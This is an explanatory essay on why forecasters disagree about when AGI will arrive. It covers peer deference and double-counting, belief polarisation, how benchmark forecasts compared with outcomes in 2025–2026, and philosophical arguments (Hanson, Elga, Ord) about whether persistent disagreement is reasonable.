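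Relying on peers makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose someone who gives short timelines a 10% probability hears that five colleagues have moved towards them, and treats each move as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the colleagues had five separate reasons, the odds should rise 32-fold, bringing the probability to 78%. If all five had read the same report, the odds should only double, bringing it to 18%. Every author at the AI Futures Project moved to 2027 in November mainly because of METR's estimate for Anthropic, so their agreement adds much less evidence than several independent forecasts would.

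One reader of Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) tries to avoid such cascades by publishing probabilities closer to their own view than to the one they hold after deferring to others. They admit that the two are hard to separate, because their own view comes partly from talking to many people.

People's forecasts also influence which field they choose. Those who expect AGI within five years have a strong reason to work on it or its risks, and are more likely to do so than those who expect it in 2060. The consensus among AI safety researchers is therefore partly a result of who joins the field. The 2023 collaboration recruited its concerned participants through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community, and most of its sceptics from among superforecasters, so the two groups came from different networks as well as holding different opinions.

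People also have incentives to state dates that suit them. AI companies can raise more money if investors think AGI is near, while academics can gain attention by defending an original position. Academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or destroy their identity. Ord points out that people who worry about AI talk a lot about early dates because those would matter most, even if they consider later ones more likely.

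These motives are a poor guide to who is right. Company leaders have the most obvious reason to exaggerate, but according to Todd, someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

Publicity can also affect which year is attached to a forecast. In the comments on Ord's essay, one of the people who wrote *AI 2027* said that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. They also gave some weight to warning people that things could happen very soon.

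### When evidence pushes people apart

Belief polarisation occurs when people who see the same evidence move further apart in their views. In a 1979 experiment, psychologists at Stanford chose students with strong views for or against the death penalty and showed them two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and the other finding that it didn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing and said it had become surer of its original position.

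Some of this can be rational. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that people reasonably look harder for flaws in surprising evidence, much as a scientist checks the equipment after a strange reading. They then find more flaws in the evidence that surprised them, so two people who began with the same studies end up with different evidence about how good those studies are. A short-timeline forecaster who reads every critique of Epoch's tests and a long-timeline forecaster who reads every critique of METR's could both become more confident.

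People can also polarise because they trust a source to different degrees. Suppose an AI company withholds a new model, saying it is too dangerous to release. Forecaster A believes the company and judges this announcement twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Forecaster B suspects the model was disappointing and judges the announcement half as likely if AGI is near. A's probability that AGI is near rises from 60% to 75%, B's falls from 15% to 8%, and the gap between them grows from 45 points to 67.

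Motivated reasoning is harder to defend. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. People also tend to overrate their own judgement. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. If each forecaster believes they reason better than the rest, they can treat every disagreement as someone else's mistake.

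Polarisation is easy to overstate, however. The students in the 1979 experiment reported their own change of mind, and people are bad at judging how their views have changed. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran large survey experiments on subjects including gun control and the minimum wage, and found little sign of backlash. People on both sides generally moved in the direction of the evidence, so they remained about as far apart as before.

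The timelines debate looks more like those later experiments. The groups in the 2023 collaboration moved slightly closer together, and Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less now than they did in 2023. Different priors and weak evidence explain their remaining disagreement better than a tendency to reject whatever the other side says.

### Forecasts have moved together

In late 2026, the AI Futures Project and Patel both moved their AGI dates sharply earlier, and Erdil's are also much earlier than they were. Todd's scoring of his earlier forecasts shows why people felt they had to revise their dates. He joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, and his forecasts for AI performance in difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) and competitive programming (LiveCodeBench Pro) were far too low, even though they were higher than most of the panel's.

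| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

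Todd blames part of his error on how he read benchmark scores. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a tiny improvement on a hard test can mean a large one is close. His median forecast for AI revenue by the end of 2026, $225 billion, may err in the other direction and prove too high.

Forecasters didn't always underestimate the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in a survey on 2025 was about right on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 62% and AI scored 82%. On FrontierMath, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Todd's forecast for a year later was lower than that, so even over 18 months, careful forecasters had very different views of the trend.

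Shared evidence has changed what counts as an early or late date more than it has brought forecasters into agreement. Ord recalls that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant 10 to 20 years, and "long timelines" meant no sign of AGI within 30. By early 2026, short meant less than five years and long meant 10 to 20. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. AI researchers' forecasts shortened by about 30% between surveys in 2022 and 2023, but individual answers still varied widely.

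This is to be expected if forecasters agree on the strength of new evidence but start from different odds. The evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, the likelihood ratio, so the ratio between any two forecasters' odds stays the same. The table shows how increasingly strong evidence for AGI by 2030 affects forecasters A and B.

| Combined likelihood ratio | A | B | Gap in percentage points |
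|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no new evidence) | 60% | 15% | 45 |
| 4 | 86% | 41% | 44 |
| 16 | 96% | 74% | 22 |
| 64 | 99% | 92% | 7 |

Evidence with a ratio of 4 would be a major event in this debate. It would nearly triple B's forecast but narrow the gap between A and B by only about one percentage point. They would nearly agree only after evidence so strong that hardly anyone could still doubt the conclusion.

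Todd's results only partly help decide between the two sides, because they count against anyone who expected slow progress on tests but not against those who expected little economic effect so far. A long-timeline forecaster can accept every score in Todd's table and still say that AI has improved fastest where developers can check the answers.

Grading a detailed scenario leaves room for interpretation too. When Lifland and Kokotajlo compared 2025 with *AI 2027*, they averaged over categories of prediction and found that AI was progressing at 58–66% of the predicted pace. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figures, which made their scenario look less accurate, but a reader could defend either method.

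Erdil has moved his dates earlier three times in a row. This is only weak evidence that he has been updating too slowly, because three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time if earlier and later moves were equally likely. His forecasts were also for somewhat different milestones. A much longer series of forecasts from many people, all for the same milestone, would show whether long-timeline forecasters are making a predictable mistake.

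### Whether it is reasonable to keep disagreeing

If the evidence doesn't settle when AGI will arrive, forecasters with different prior beliefs may all be reasoning well. On the most permissive view that Cowen and Hanson discuss, priors are like tastes, and none is more rational than another. But that would make almost any belief rational, including certainty that AGI will arrive next week.

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) sets a stricter standard. People who keep an unusual prior should have some reason to think that its source tracks the truth better than the sources of other people's priors. Kokotajlo could point to his forecasts from 2023, which have held up better than Erdil's. Erdil could point to the many past predictions of sudden transformation that failed. Both are arguments about track records, which other people can check. Claiming to have thought about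 the question more carefully would be a much worse defence, because the other side can claim the same.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) partly defends standing firm. In messy disputes, people disagree about many related questions, so neither side has a neutral way to decide whether the other is an equally good judge. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about compute, transfer and the value of long arguments as well as about the date. If Erdil thinks Kokotajlo is wrong about most of these, he has some reason to discount Kokotajlo's date. Still, this defence makes it too easy to dismiss anyone whose views differ greatly from one's own.

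Elga also considers when people should adopt the opinion they expect to hold later. Bob, who plans to drink this evening, may expect to be sure at midnight that he can drive safely, but that expectation gives him no reason to believe it now. Similarly, Barnett's argument that Erdil should "update all the way" holds if Erdil expects better evidence to move his forecast earlier, but not if he only expects to get caught up in other people's excitement.

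Hanson has since moved to an intermediate view of whether disagreement is irrational, writing in *On Disagreement, Again* that he finds the arguments on both sides persuasive. That view seems right for AGI, where both camps include well-informed people who have changed their forecasts in response to evidence.

Ord argues for a broad distribution because, when informed people disagree this much, a narrow forecast gives too little weight to the possibility that someone else understands the matter better. His median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away. Kokotajlo's forecast at the time was also broad. His median for AI at least as good as top experts at nearly everything was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord suspects that some disputes about timelines arise because people describe different parts of similar distributions.

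Taking other people's views seriously can make early dates seem more likely. The reader who worried about cascades gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years. Deferring to others made their median somewhat later but also raised their probability for the earliest dates. If everyone published only such blended forecasts, nobody could tell how much independent evidence lay behind them. Forecasters could avoid this by publishing two distributions, one based on their own reasoning and one that they would act on after considering everyone else's views.
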